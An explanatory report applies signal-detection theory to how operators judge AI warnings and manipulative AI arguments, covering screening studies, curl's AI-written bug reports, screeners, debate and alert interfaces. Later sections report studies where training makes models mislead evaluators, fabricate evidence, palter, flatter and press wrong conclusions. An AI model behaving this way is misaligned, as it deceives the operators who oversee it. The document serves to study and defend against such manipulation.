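A smaller experiment separates the effect of a finding's source from the effect of knowing that source. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed a first reader's marks on 220 women's mammograms. The first reader was either software or another radiologist, and the reviewers knew which in only half of the cases. They dismissed 13 of 316 correct findings, all from the software. Six of these dismissals happened when the source was hidden, so distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation. These cancers were mostly small or subtle, and the software's many false marks may have drawn attention away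 from them. Telling reviewers the source raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%, and they dismissed seven correct findings instead of six. With so few dismissals, the study could easily have missed a real increase in how often reviewers dismiss correct findings when they know the source.

Experience may make people reject AI advice more often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected 104 of 499 AI diagnoses that differed from their own, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104 cases. Professors rejected 34% and junior doctors in training 20%. After a rejection, the professors' final diagnoses were right more often than average, but less than half the time.

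Pharmacists did far better in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. They received 77 AI alerts about prescriptions and overrode 11, of which 10 were false. Five of the 66 they accepted were false.

| AI alerts | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 67% | 2% |
| Breast cancers found at the original screening | 74% | 4% |
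| Breast cancers found later | 74% | 76% |

The prescription figures give a d′ of about 2.6, although they rest on only 15 false alerts and two pharmacists. A pharmacist can check an alert against the prescription and a reference book, but someone reading a mammogram three years before the tumour is found may have nothing to check the alert against. Clinicians lost few of the warnings they could confirm themselves, but most of those that would have told them something new.

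### AI-written reports of security flaws

The closest parallel to the payments company comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Anyone can warn its small team of maintainers about a suspected security flaw. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the results on his blog, so readers can follow how the quality of these warnings changed as AI took over writing them.

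| Period | Share of reports that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2024 | 15% | Cash rewards |
| January to early July 2025 | about 5% | Cash rewards |
| March and April 2026 | 15–16% | No rewards |
| November 2026 (one AI scan with 45 findings) | 11% | No rewards, and maintainers handle lesser flaws in public |

The first figure is from daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), which covers 477 reports, another 19% of which described ordinary bugs. By the following summer, about a fifth of all reports were "AI slop", plausible text about flaws that did not exist, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. At a confirmation rate of 5%, that comes to 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability.

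Most slop was probably honest error in the sense used here, since an invented flaw is usually a hallucination, but the people who submitted it had a motive to exaggerate. According to LWN's account of a talk by Stenberg, curl paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, and he believes this is why submitters labelled every report critical. With every report labelled the same way, the label no longer helped anyone choose between them. Asking submitters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then they stopped admitting to it.

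The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By April, slop had almost disappeared, reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, and nearly all of them involved AI, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Ending the rewards may have reduced the slop somewhat, but better AI models probably helped too, since maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

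If curl had adopted a rule in 2025 to reject anything that looked AI-written, which would have seemed reasonable then, by April 2026 the rule would have discarded around 15 real vulnerabilities in every 100 reports. The number of reports had doubled and the confirmed share had tripled, so the project would have lost about six times as many real vulnerabilities per week as it would have from an equally sweeping rejection in mid-2025. Some people still urge the project to ignore such reports, and Stenberg answers that real flaws leave users vulnerable no matter who finds them. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher using the company's AI scanner reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which in rare conditions would let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg writes that the maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward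 by two weeks.

Correct warnings can also overwhelm the people who receive them. For all of July 2026, the maintainers refused vulnerability reports from everyone except customers with support contracts, and told people to report their findings in August. The project in effect had a threshold low enough to reject every other report that month, although its reason was that the maintainers were exhausted and needed rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where others can help assess them.

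The number of lost warnings also depends on what counts as a correct one. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. So 11% of the warnings were correct if only confirmed vulnerabilities count, and 91% were if ordinary bugs count too. The maintainers had also recently raised their bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. An operator who dismissed the whole batch because its findings were overstated would have lost five minor vulnerabilities and 36 bugs worth fixing.

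### When another channel carries the warning

A lost warning does no harm if the same information reaches someone who acts on it in time. For example, the engineer at the payments company can reject the AI system's message without harm if an automated test also detects the double charge and blocks the release. The number of harmful losses is roughly the number of lost warnings multiplied by the share of faults that nothing else reveals in time. If other checks find four faults in five, only 3 of the 15 lost warnings in the example are harmful, and 5 of the 25 after the course. The course then causes about 1.3 harmful losses for each extra catch instead of six. Other safeguards may also limit the damage from an accepted manipulative argument, in which case each catch prevents less harm too.

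Curl receives many duplicate reports. People can report the same flaw several days in a row, and the maintainer of another project, HAProxy, has seen the same thing, according to etn.se's *New problem*. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have reported the flaws found in the November scan if curl had not asked for it. Wrongly rejecting one report may therefore do very little harm.

Repeating a warning protects an operator only if the rejections are independent. If three warnings describe the same fault and each has a 31% chance of rejection, the operator will reject all three 3% of the time. At the 50% false-alarm rate after the course, the figure rises to 13%. But someone who dismisses the first message as typical AI exaggeration will probably dismiss the second and third for the same reason. At curl, a rule against AI-written reports would reject every copy of a warning, because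 nearly all reports now involve AI.

The other channel may also be too slow. All 93 cancers in Warren and colleagues' study were eventually found by another route, but 52 of them were found about three years later. An attacker may find a security flaw before the maintainers hear about it another way, since anyone can run the same AI tools that the researchers use. If a flaw is easy to rediscover, someone is more likely to report it to the maintainers again, but an attacker is also more likely to find and exploit it.

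Companies can remove these other channels without noticing. If the payments company drops its slow load tests because an AI system now reviews the code, the engineer's false-alarm rate stays the same, but a double charge is more likely to reach customers when the warning about it is lost.

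## Checking claims, and other ways to improve discrimination

A company that loses too many warnings can persuade its operators to raise their suspicion threshold, but they will then accept more manipulative arguments. Better discrimination reduces both errors. If the operator in the running example improves from a d′ of 1 to 2 and keeps the threshold near the midpoint between the two averages, the false-alarm rate falls from 31% to 16% and the hit rate rises from about 70% to 84%. The midpoint is then one standard deviation from each average instead of half of one, so fewer arguments of either kind fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

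Courses have rarely produced anything like this improvement. Operators may gain more from collecting extra evidence before they decide.

### When a check pays

The engineer who reads about the double charge could rerun the load test before deciding. Here q is again the probability, after reading, that the argument is manipulative, M is the loss from a miss and W is the loss from a false alarm. Accepting the argument has an expected loss of q × M, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − q) × W. A perfect check avoids both losses, so it is worth running whenever the loss from running it is less than either expected loss.

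That smaller loss is greatest at the old threshold, where accepting and rejecting are equally bad. If a miss loses 100 hours and a false alarm loses one, the smaller loss never exceeds 0.99 hours, so even a perfect check is not worth an hour of the engineer's time.

Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose a check costs t, passes a share m of manipulative arguments and fails a share f of honest ones. The expected loss from checking is

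t + q × m × M + (1 − q) × f × W

Comparing this with the losses from accepting and rejecting gives two limits for q:

lower limit = (t + fW) / [(1 − m)M + fW]

upper limit = [(1 − f)W − t] / [(1 − f)W + mM]

The operator should accept below the lower limit, reject above the upper one and check in between. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, checking is never worthwhile.

Suppose the check takes 15 minutes, passes 10% of manipulative arguments and fails 5% of honest ones. The limits are then 0.33% and 6.4%. With a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 1, these limits correspond to cut-offs of −0.61 and 2.41 on the scale of apparent manipulativeness.

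| Response | Honest arguments (of 990) | Manipulative arguments (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept (below −0.61) | 270 | 0.5 |
| Check (−0.61 to 2.41) | 713 | 8.7 |
| Reject (above 2.41) | 8 | 0.8 |

After the checks, the operator has made 1.4 misses and 44 false alarms and spent 180 hours checking. The total loss is about 365 hours, compared with 614 for the best single threshold. The operator now loses about 2 of the 50 correct warnings instead of 15. Checking all 1,000 arguments would result in a total loss of about 400 hours, so when checks are this quick, reading for signs of manipulation saves only 35 hours.

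Checking helps even more with warnings, where a false alarm loses ten hours in the earlier example. The cut-offs move to 0.31 and 4.99, and almost no argument reaches the upper one. An operator should therefore almost always check a suspicious warning rather than reject it outright. Per 1,000 warnings, this policy loses about 600 hours, while accepting them all loses 1,000 and the best single threshold loses only slightly less.

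The calculation assumes that a check's mistakes are unrelated to how the argument looks. A manipulator good enough to deceive the reader might also get past the check, especially if the operator searches for whatever the message suggests. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A check that mostly turns up support for the argument has a large m, and may be worse than no check if it also takes an hour.

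### Claims that anyone can test

A check is most reliable when its result doesn't depend on trusting the AI system. Suppose the system attaches to its warning a short test that places one order under heavy load and counts the charges. The engineer reads the test and runs it on the company's own server. If two charges appear, the fault exists, whatever the system's motives and however urgent its message. The test doesn't measure the system's honesty, but that honesty doesn't affect whether customers are charged twice.

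This also divides the work sensibly, because a fault that takes days to find may take minutes to confirm. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. A company could therefore ask its AI system to include a reproducible test with every warning that allows one.

Manipulation is still possible. A rigged test might place the order twice itself, so the engineer has to read the test. A system could also overwhelm operators with real but trivial faults, or use a real fault to justify a harmful remedy. Reassurance is harder to test than a warning, because one failing test proves that a fault exists, but any number of passing tests can still miss one.

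Many important warnings don't come with a decisive test:

- The fault may appear only under conditions that the company can't reproduce, such as a million customers paying at once.
- The evidence may arrive too late, as with the tumours that other screening found three years after the software had flagged them.
- Testing may cause the harm, for example if the warning says that a command will erase the only copy of a database.
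- The warning may concern what people will do, how much risk is acceptable, or the hidden aims of a colleague or another AI system.

Operators can still test parts of such warnings. For example, the warning "The database will run out of space in March" depends on two measurements and an assumption about growth. An engineer can repeat the measurements and then only has to judge the assumption.

### Alerts during the conversation

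Other aids annotate an AI system's messages as they arrive. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface called DISARM with 488 people who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent secretly steered all of them towards a harmful belief. About half saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then saw tags under the manipulative replies naming the type of pressure, and could click to see the tactic, the words used and the possible aim.

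Participants moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. But every agent was manipulative, so the experiment could not produce a false alarm, and the result could reflect either better discrimination or blanket distrust.

The participants' ratings don't show which of these happened. People who used DISARM rated the agent and its advice worse on all ten measures, from honesty of intention to competence, and a manipulative agent may have deserved those ratings. Their belief that AI assistants in general have users' interests in mind also fell more than the other group's, which looks more like blanket distrust. Three other attitudes to AI assistants fell about equally in both groups.

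DISARM also took its tags from the agent's own plan for each reply, an advantage no ordinary product would have. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier agreed with two human judges barely more than chance would predict, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The alerts also led to little checking within the chat. Only 21 of the 1,927 messages from people using DISARM demanded sources or proof.

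*AI Watchdog* used a detector that worked from the text and made mistakes. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. In 10 of its 28 messages, the chatbot had instructions to flatter, favour a brand or manipulate in some other way. In one group, a cartoon dog barked when the detector flagged manipulation, and people could dismiss the alert. This group followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in a group without alerts. Another group had to type a reply to each alert before continuing and followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either figure. Briefings before the conversation had no reliable effect.

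Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The dismissable alerts changed what people did but did not measurably change what they reported noticing. In one task, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival, and participants could look up both hotels through links. Half of the group without alerts chose the hotel the chatbot praised, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable alerts. The alerts may have worked best where they prompted an easy check, although this evidence comes from a single choice by two groups of 30.

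A lower suspicion threshold could also explain the overall drop in compliance. The threshold would have to fall by about half a standard deviation, as much as it did after the course in the earlier example. Participants also made choices after neutral messages, but the compliance rate includes only choices made after manipulative ones.

Adding groups that talk to an honest agent, with and without the aid, would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose honest advice moves beliefs by 15 points without DISARM. If it moves them just as far with DISARM, the aid has improved discrimination. If it moves them by only 3 points, the aid has produced blanket distrust. The honest agent should give some correct but unwelcome warnings. The aid should also raise false alerts as often as a real detector would, because a perfect detector would never tag the honest agent's replies, and the experiment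 would then test only the opening notice.

### Asking the AI system to defend its argument

Operators may try to check an argument by asking the AI system for its reasons. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, the model produced apologies and flattery without changing its conclusion, and then used a wider range of rhetoric.

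An honest system with a correct warning should also defend it with more data, so the difficulty would remain even if newer models concede more readily than GPT-4, which is several generations old. Additional reasons help an operator only if an honest system is more likely to produce them than a manipulative one. Training operators to treat persistence as a sign of manipulation could make them reject a system for standing by a true warning. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI models to criticise the answers.

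Questioning a model can expose its errors when it contradicts itself. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an older OpenAI model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right 75% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every first answer. In 72 conversations, people ended up with the right answer even though the model's first answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer when questioned.

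### Opposing AI advocates

A second AI model can argue for the opposite conclusion. The operator then compares two arguments instead of comparing one with a threshold, so a general distrust of AI affects both arguments and should partly cancel out. The operator's preference for their own plan would not cancel out, because only one of the arguments is against that plan.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing answers. People chose the right answer 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single advocate, assigned to either the true or the false answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

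The gain from debate looks large partly because that group started below 50%. The two groups had about 90 and 80 people, and their final accuracies do not differ reliably. An accuracy of 57.6% in a choice between two arguments corresponds to a d′ of only 0.27. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single advocate lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%.

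Recchia and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Half of their participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which did not reliably improve their overall accuracy. They did better when the model's first answer was wrong. However, they moved less towards its answer in general, and there was no reliable sign that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower threshold would have much the same effect. Debaters can also manipulate, as Liu and colleagues showed with detective stories.

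Several judges may do better than one. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups that voted after the debate, giving more weight to confident members, were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing. Confidence could also help a company decide which verdicts to check. Judgements made after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 27.6% of judgements reached that level of confidence, so nearly three-quarters would have needed checking.

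Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### AI models as screeners

A company could have an AI model read every argument before the operator does. That model would also have a threshold, which may be unusually high or low. To choose a detector for *AI Watchdog*, the researchers tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 90 messages each. Of the 60 messages scripted as neutral, one model wrongly flagged 3 and another flagged 54. That range is almost as wide as the one among the Air Force technicians who inspected metal for cracks.

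The model they chose had a d′ of about 2.9 in this trial and about 1.8 in the experiment itself, where it flagged 87% of the messages scripted as manipulative and 25% of the neutral ones. At a base rate of 1%, only about one in 29 of its alerts would be right, and an operator who rejected every flagged argument would lose a quarter of the honest ones.

The same alerts can help decide what to check. In the example with the 15-minute check, an alert raises the probability of manipulation from 1% to about 3.5%, which is between the two limits. Without an alert, the probability falls to about 0.17%, and the operator should accept the argument. Checking only the flagged arguments would take about 250 checks per 1,000 arguments instead of 720, and would reduce the total loss from 365 hours to about 290. But real manipulation is probably harder to detect than the scripted kind, since the chatbot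 had explicit instructions to use tactics such as complimenting the user's taste.

A sentence in the screener's instructions can shift its threshold substantially. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether people or AI had written a set of German texts, and told them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Raising the stated share moved the models' threshold towards answering "AI" by an average of 1.19 standard deviations. Their d′ changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. If a manipulation screener with a d′ of 1 lowered its threshold by 1.19 from the midpoint, it would reject 95% of manipulative arguments and 75% of honest ones. A company that wrote "manipulation is common" into the instructions might therefore get a screener that rejects most arguments, including honest ones.

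Some shift is correct, because the best threshold depends on the base rate. To judge the size of the shift, Laubrock compared six models with an ideal observer, both before and after post-training (the stages that turn a model trained on plain text into an assistant). When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, the ideal observer's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) would rise by ln(16), or 2.77. Before post-training, the models' log-odds rose by between 0.18 and 1.40. After it, five of the six rose by between 3.67 and 10.93, so these five went from using the base rate too little to using it too much. The sixth hardly changed. The exact size of the rise depended on the wording.

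Post-training also lowered the d′ of the models' answers by 0.34 on average. The models' internal states still contained the information needed for good answers. Simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on these states typically achieved a d′ between 1.35 and 3.70, depending on the type of text, while many of the models' own answers were close to guessing or worse. But post-training repaired the answers of several models that had done poorly at judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

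The results give a company reason to test a screener on its own messages, although these models were small and were judging who wrote a text, not whether it manipulates. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news articles to one model's training, its answers improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became worse than guessing for chat messages. A screener trained on code reviews could fail in the same way on emails. The company can measure the screener's hit and false-alarm rates on labelled examples of each kind of message, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

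### Judging without the aid

People who rely on an aid may become worse at judging without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people who judged news items, each a headline with a picture, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a fact-checking chatbot and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

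Almost all of the decline came from people taking fake items for real, while their accuracy on real items stayed about the same. If only their threshold had changed, they would also have recognised more of the real items, so their discrimination seems to have fallen.

The loss may have been temporary, since accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, did not fall significantly over the four weeks. Tiredness after a long discussion could explain part of the pattern, and the study had no comparison group that never used the chatbot. Still, the results show no sign that the discussions taught a lasting skill.

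How the aid works may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fake items at the start of sessions, and those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to do worse. These are exploratory correlations, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. A company can check whether its own operators are losing skill by switching the aid off for some of the test arguments it mixes into their ordinary work.

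## When the persuader adapts to the screen

A check or screener that works today may stop working if the arguments change in response to it. Developers train AI systems partly on people's reactions, so the arguments operators accept now can influence the ones they receive later. The bell curves and the base rate may then change.

### Training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both.

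Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program. After the models' RLHF training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, although hardly any more were correct.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Implied fall in d′ |
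|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.62 |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.61 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.48 |

The last column assumes that evaluators accepted right outputs as often as before. If they accepted more of them, part of the change was a higher suspicion threshold. For the general reward model, a rough calculation can separate this effect from a fall in d′. The language model chose between two answers and was right about half the time, both before and after training, while the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. With a threshold near the midpoint, d′ would have fallen from about 0.47 to 0.09. These figures cover wrong answers, not manipulative ones, but the trained models did defend their wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence.

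The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories. When they supplied the full text and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model's reward no longer rose while its accuracy fell. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

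Both sides' points suggest that approval is most dangerous as a training signal when the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't recognise it. The model can then learn little except how to sound right. An operator who approves or rejects warnings with no way to check them is this kind of grader.

Later studies have more often measured what models say than how well people can tell when it is misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

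Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with AI models. In some conversations, a reward model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. With open models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. However, the inaccurate claims do not seem to explain the greater persuasion. The persuasive conversations contained many more claims of every kind, and once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, inaccurate ones had no detectable extra effect.

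The most direct recent test is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). A model acted as prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and could use only a fixed list of evidence, so fabrications were easy to count. The researchers rewarded it almost entirely for moving a juror towards conviction. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabrications rose during training from about one per trial to more than six. However, the juror was another AI model, so the result doesn't directly measure people's d′. The later fabrications were also easier to recognise as false, which suggests that training increased their number without making them subtler.

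Deducting reward for each misleading or coercive tactic cut their number by more than half, but it also made the model less persuasive than it would otherwise have been. Most of the reduction was in coercion, such as threats and pressure, and less was in distortion of the facts. This matters for screening because an operator can see pressure in the message itself but may need other evidence to notice a distortion.

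### Persuasiveness as evidence

An operator who knows about this training might distrust any argument that seems unusually convincing. This makes sense only if manipulative arguments are more likely than honest ones to be that convincing, which means the likelihood ratio is above 1.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this ratio. In the first study, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The chatbot moved belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

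Belief moved by at least 40 points in 7% of people who heard the case for the conspiracy theory and in 16% of those who heard the case against it, a ratio of 0.44. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, someone whose belief moved that far would have a 30% chance of having heard the case for the conspiracy. Yet people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. Persuasiveness can therefore count for or against an argument, depending on how the operator measures it. The comparison between honest and dishonest persuasion is imperfect, because the chatbot was allowed to lie on both sides, and about 12% of its claims against the theories were false.

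Manipulation could also produce arguments at both extremes. Some manipulators have little to work with and argue feebly, while others ignore the facts and build a stronger case than honest evidence usually allows. Suppose both kinds of argument are equally convincing on average, but the manipulative ones vary twice as much. If x is an argument's distance from the average, in standard deviations of the honest arguments, then

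likelihood ratio = ½ × e^(3x²/8)

An argument of average strength halves the odds that it is manipulative, while one 2.5 standard deviations stronger or weaker than average multiplies them by about five. If the base rate of manipulation is 1% and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should reject arguments more than 1.35 standard deviations from the average in either direction.

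| Rule | Manipulative arguments rejected | Honest arguments rejected | Loss per 1,000 arguments (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |
| Reject everything | 100% | 100% | 990 |
| Reject only the most convincing | 25% | 9% | 838 |
| Reject both extremes | 50% | 18% | 676 |

The two curves have the same average, so a d′ calculated from their averages would be 0, and a company might conclude that persuasiveness was useless as a clue. *Remarks on the monotonicity of default probabilities*, a paper on credit scoring, gives the general condition. If the likelihood ratio does not rise or fall steadily with a score, simple cut-offs on that score waste some of its information.

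A second cut-off can also do harm if the company misjudges how widely each kind of argument varies in strength. If honest arguments vary more, arguments of middling strength are the most suspect, and an operator who rejects the most convincing ones will reject mostly honest arguments. The large changes of mind in Costello and colleagues' study fit this pattern better than the one in the table. Even correct cut-offs may stop working, because a source rewarded when its arguments are accepted will tend to produce fewer of whatever kind operators reject.

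### Deterrence

The base rate may also respond to the threshold. Suppose a source gains G when a manipulative argument succeeds and loses L when an operator catches it, perhaps because the company withdraws some of its permissions. Manipulation pays only if (1 − H) × G is greater than H × L, or

H < G / (G + L)

Game theorists call this an inspection game: one side decides how often to cheat, and the other decides how strictly to inspect. If the hit rate is above the limit, G / (G + L), the source stops manipulating and the operator has a reason to relax. Manipulation becomes more common if the hit rate is below the limit, which gives the operator a reason to be stricter. Neither side has a reason to change when the hit rate equals the limit and the base rate makes the operator's threshold the best choice. The table again assumes that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

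| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, penalty equal to the gain | 50% | 16% | 0.60% |
| d′ = 1, penalty four times the gain | 20% | 3% | 0.26% |
| d′ = 2, penalty equal to the gain | 50% | 2% | 0.14% |

Better discrimination reduces attempts and false alarms, but the hit rate stays at 50% because the source's gains and losses determine it. A company that judged its training by the hit rate alone would see no improvement, even though attempts had fallen by more than three-quarters.

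The operator can do better still by committing to a threshold in advance. In the first situation, a threshold just below 1.0 would catch slightly more than half of the manipulative arguments, so a source that knew this would stop trying to manipulate. The remaining false alarms would waste about 159 hours per 1,000 arguments, compared with a total loss of about 459 hours at the balance point. But every rejection would then be a false alarm, so nobody could tell from the records whether the screening had deterred manipulation or there had never been any.

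This model assumes a source that knows the hit rate and cares about the penalty. Penalties don't deter hallucinations, or a system that expects a gain, G, from a single success far larger than any penalty. There is some evidence that incentives matter, though. Wei and colleagues' penalties reduced misleading tactics during training, and AI slop almost disappeared from curl's vulnerability reports after the project stopped paying for them, although better models probably helped.

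### When honest warnings stop

Screening can also deter honest arguments. Suppose a system gains V when an operator accepts a correct warning and loses w whenever it gives a warning. It will warn only if (1 − F) × V is greater than w.

Training a system on users' ratings could teach it to give fewer warnings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people each use one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy or get feedback on their writing. In a separate test in which a simulated user pushed for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. They did not reliably prefer the two flattering versions to the ordinary one, so the study gives clearer evidence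 that disagreement lowers ratings than that flattery raises them.

If w is 60% of V, the system stops warning once the false-alarm rate exceeds 40%. In the running example, a course raised that rate from 31% to 50%, so the company rejected 25 of 50 correct warnings. If the system adapted this way, the company would receive none of the 50, and its records would not show them as rejections.

The silence would also make the remaining warnings more suspect. In an earlier example, the operator received 495 honest warnings and 20 manipulative ones, so 3.9% were manipulative. If honest systems withheld nine in ten of their warnings, that share would rise to 29%. Operators who investigated the warnings they had rejected would find a higher share of manipulation than before and might take this as proof that their suspicion had been right.

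A system might instead argue more forcefully. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor against two kinds of juror, one who began at a 50% chance of conviction and one who began at 10%. After training, it used false information in 73% of trials against the first juror and in nearly all trials against the second. That model's only real goal was to persuade, so an honest system might not start lying under the same pressure. It might still add urgency or repeat itself, which operators may read as signs of manipulation. If this moved honest warnings half a standard deviation closer to manipulative ones, d′ would fall from 1 to 0.5. With the threshold unchanged, operators would reject 50% of honest warnings instead of 31%.

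Companies can limit both reactions by not training the system on whether operators accepted its warnings. They could instead train it on whether the faults were real, which would reward accuracy but require someone to investigate the rejected warnings too.

### Refusing to act on any argument

An operator could also decide in advance never to act on AI arguments of a certain kind, however convincing. Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) makes a general case for this. Alexander describes reading books of pseudohistory that seemed obviously correct, then rebuttals that seemed just as correct, then rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric authors, whose theories were equally convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not judge arguments in that field and should accept the historians' consensus.

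In signal-detection terms, Alexander's d′ in that field was 0, so hearing another argument should not have changed his mind. He limits the policy of disregarding arguments to notoriously deceptive ones in fields he knows little about, and otherwise mostly trusts his own reasoning. He thinks many people are right to apply the policy more widely, because a skilled talker could argue them into almost anything.

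Highly persuasive AI would strengthen the case for making a rule beforehand. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, describes a hypothetical test in which people are told that an AI system may lie to them and show them fake evidence, and then talk to it. The essay counts the system as highly persuasive if about half of them come away trusting it more than any other source. Suspicion during the conversation would be little protection against such a system, since the conversation would change how suspicious people were, but a rule made beforehand might still hold.

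The essay gives this level of persuasion only a 15% chance of arriving at least a year before AI that can plan over long periods, and calls its numbers "very made-up". One reason for doubt is that humans evolved under pressure to resist manipulation as well as to manipulate others, so there should be few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to control someone. But the AI is not a stranger to its operators. The essay also describes an assistant that people learn to trust on everyday matters, where they can see that it is right, and then trust just as much on matters they can't judge. An engineer who has watched a system find real bugs for a year is in much the same position as those people.

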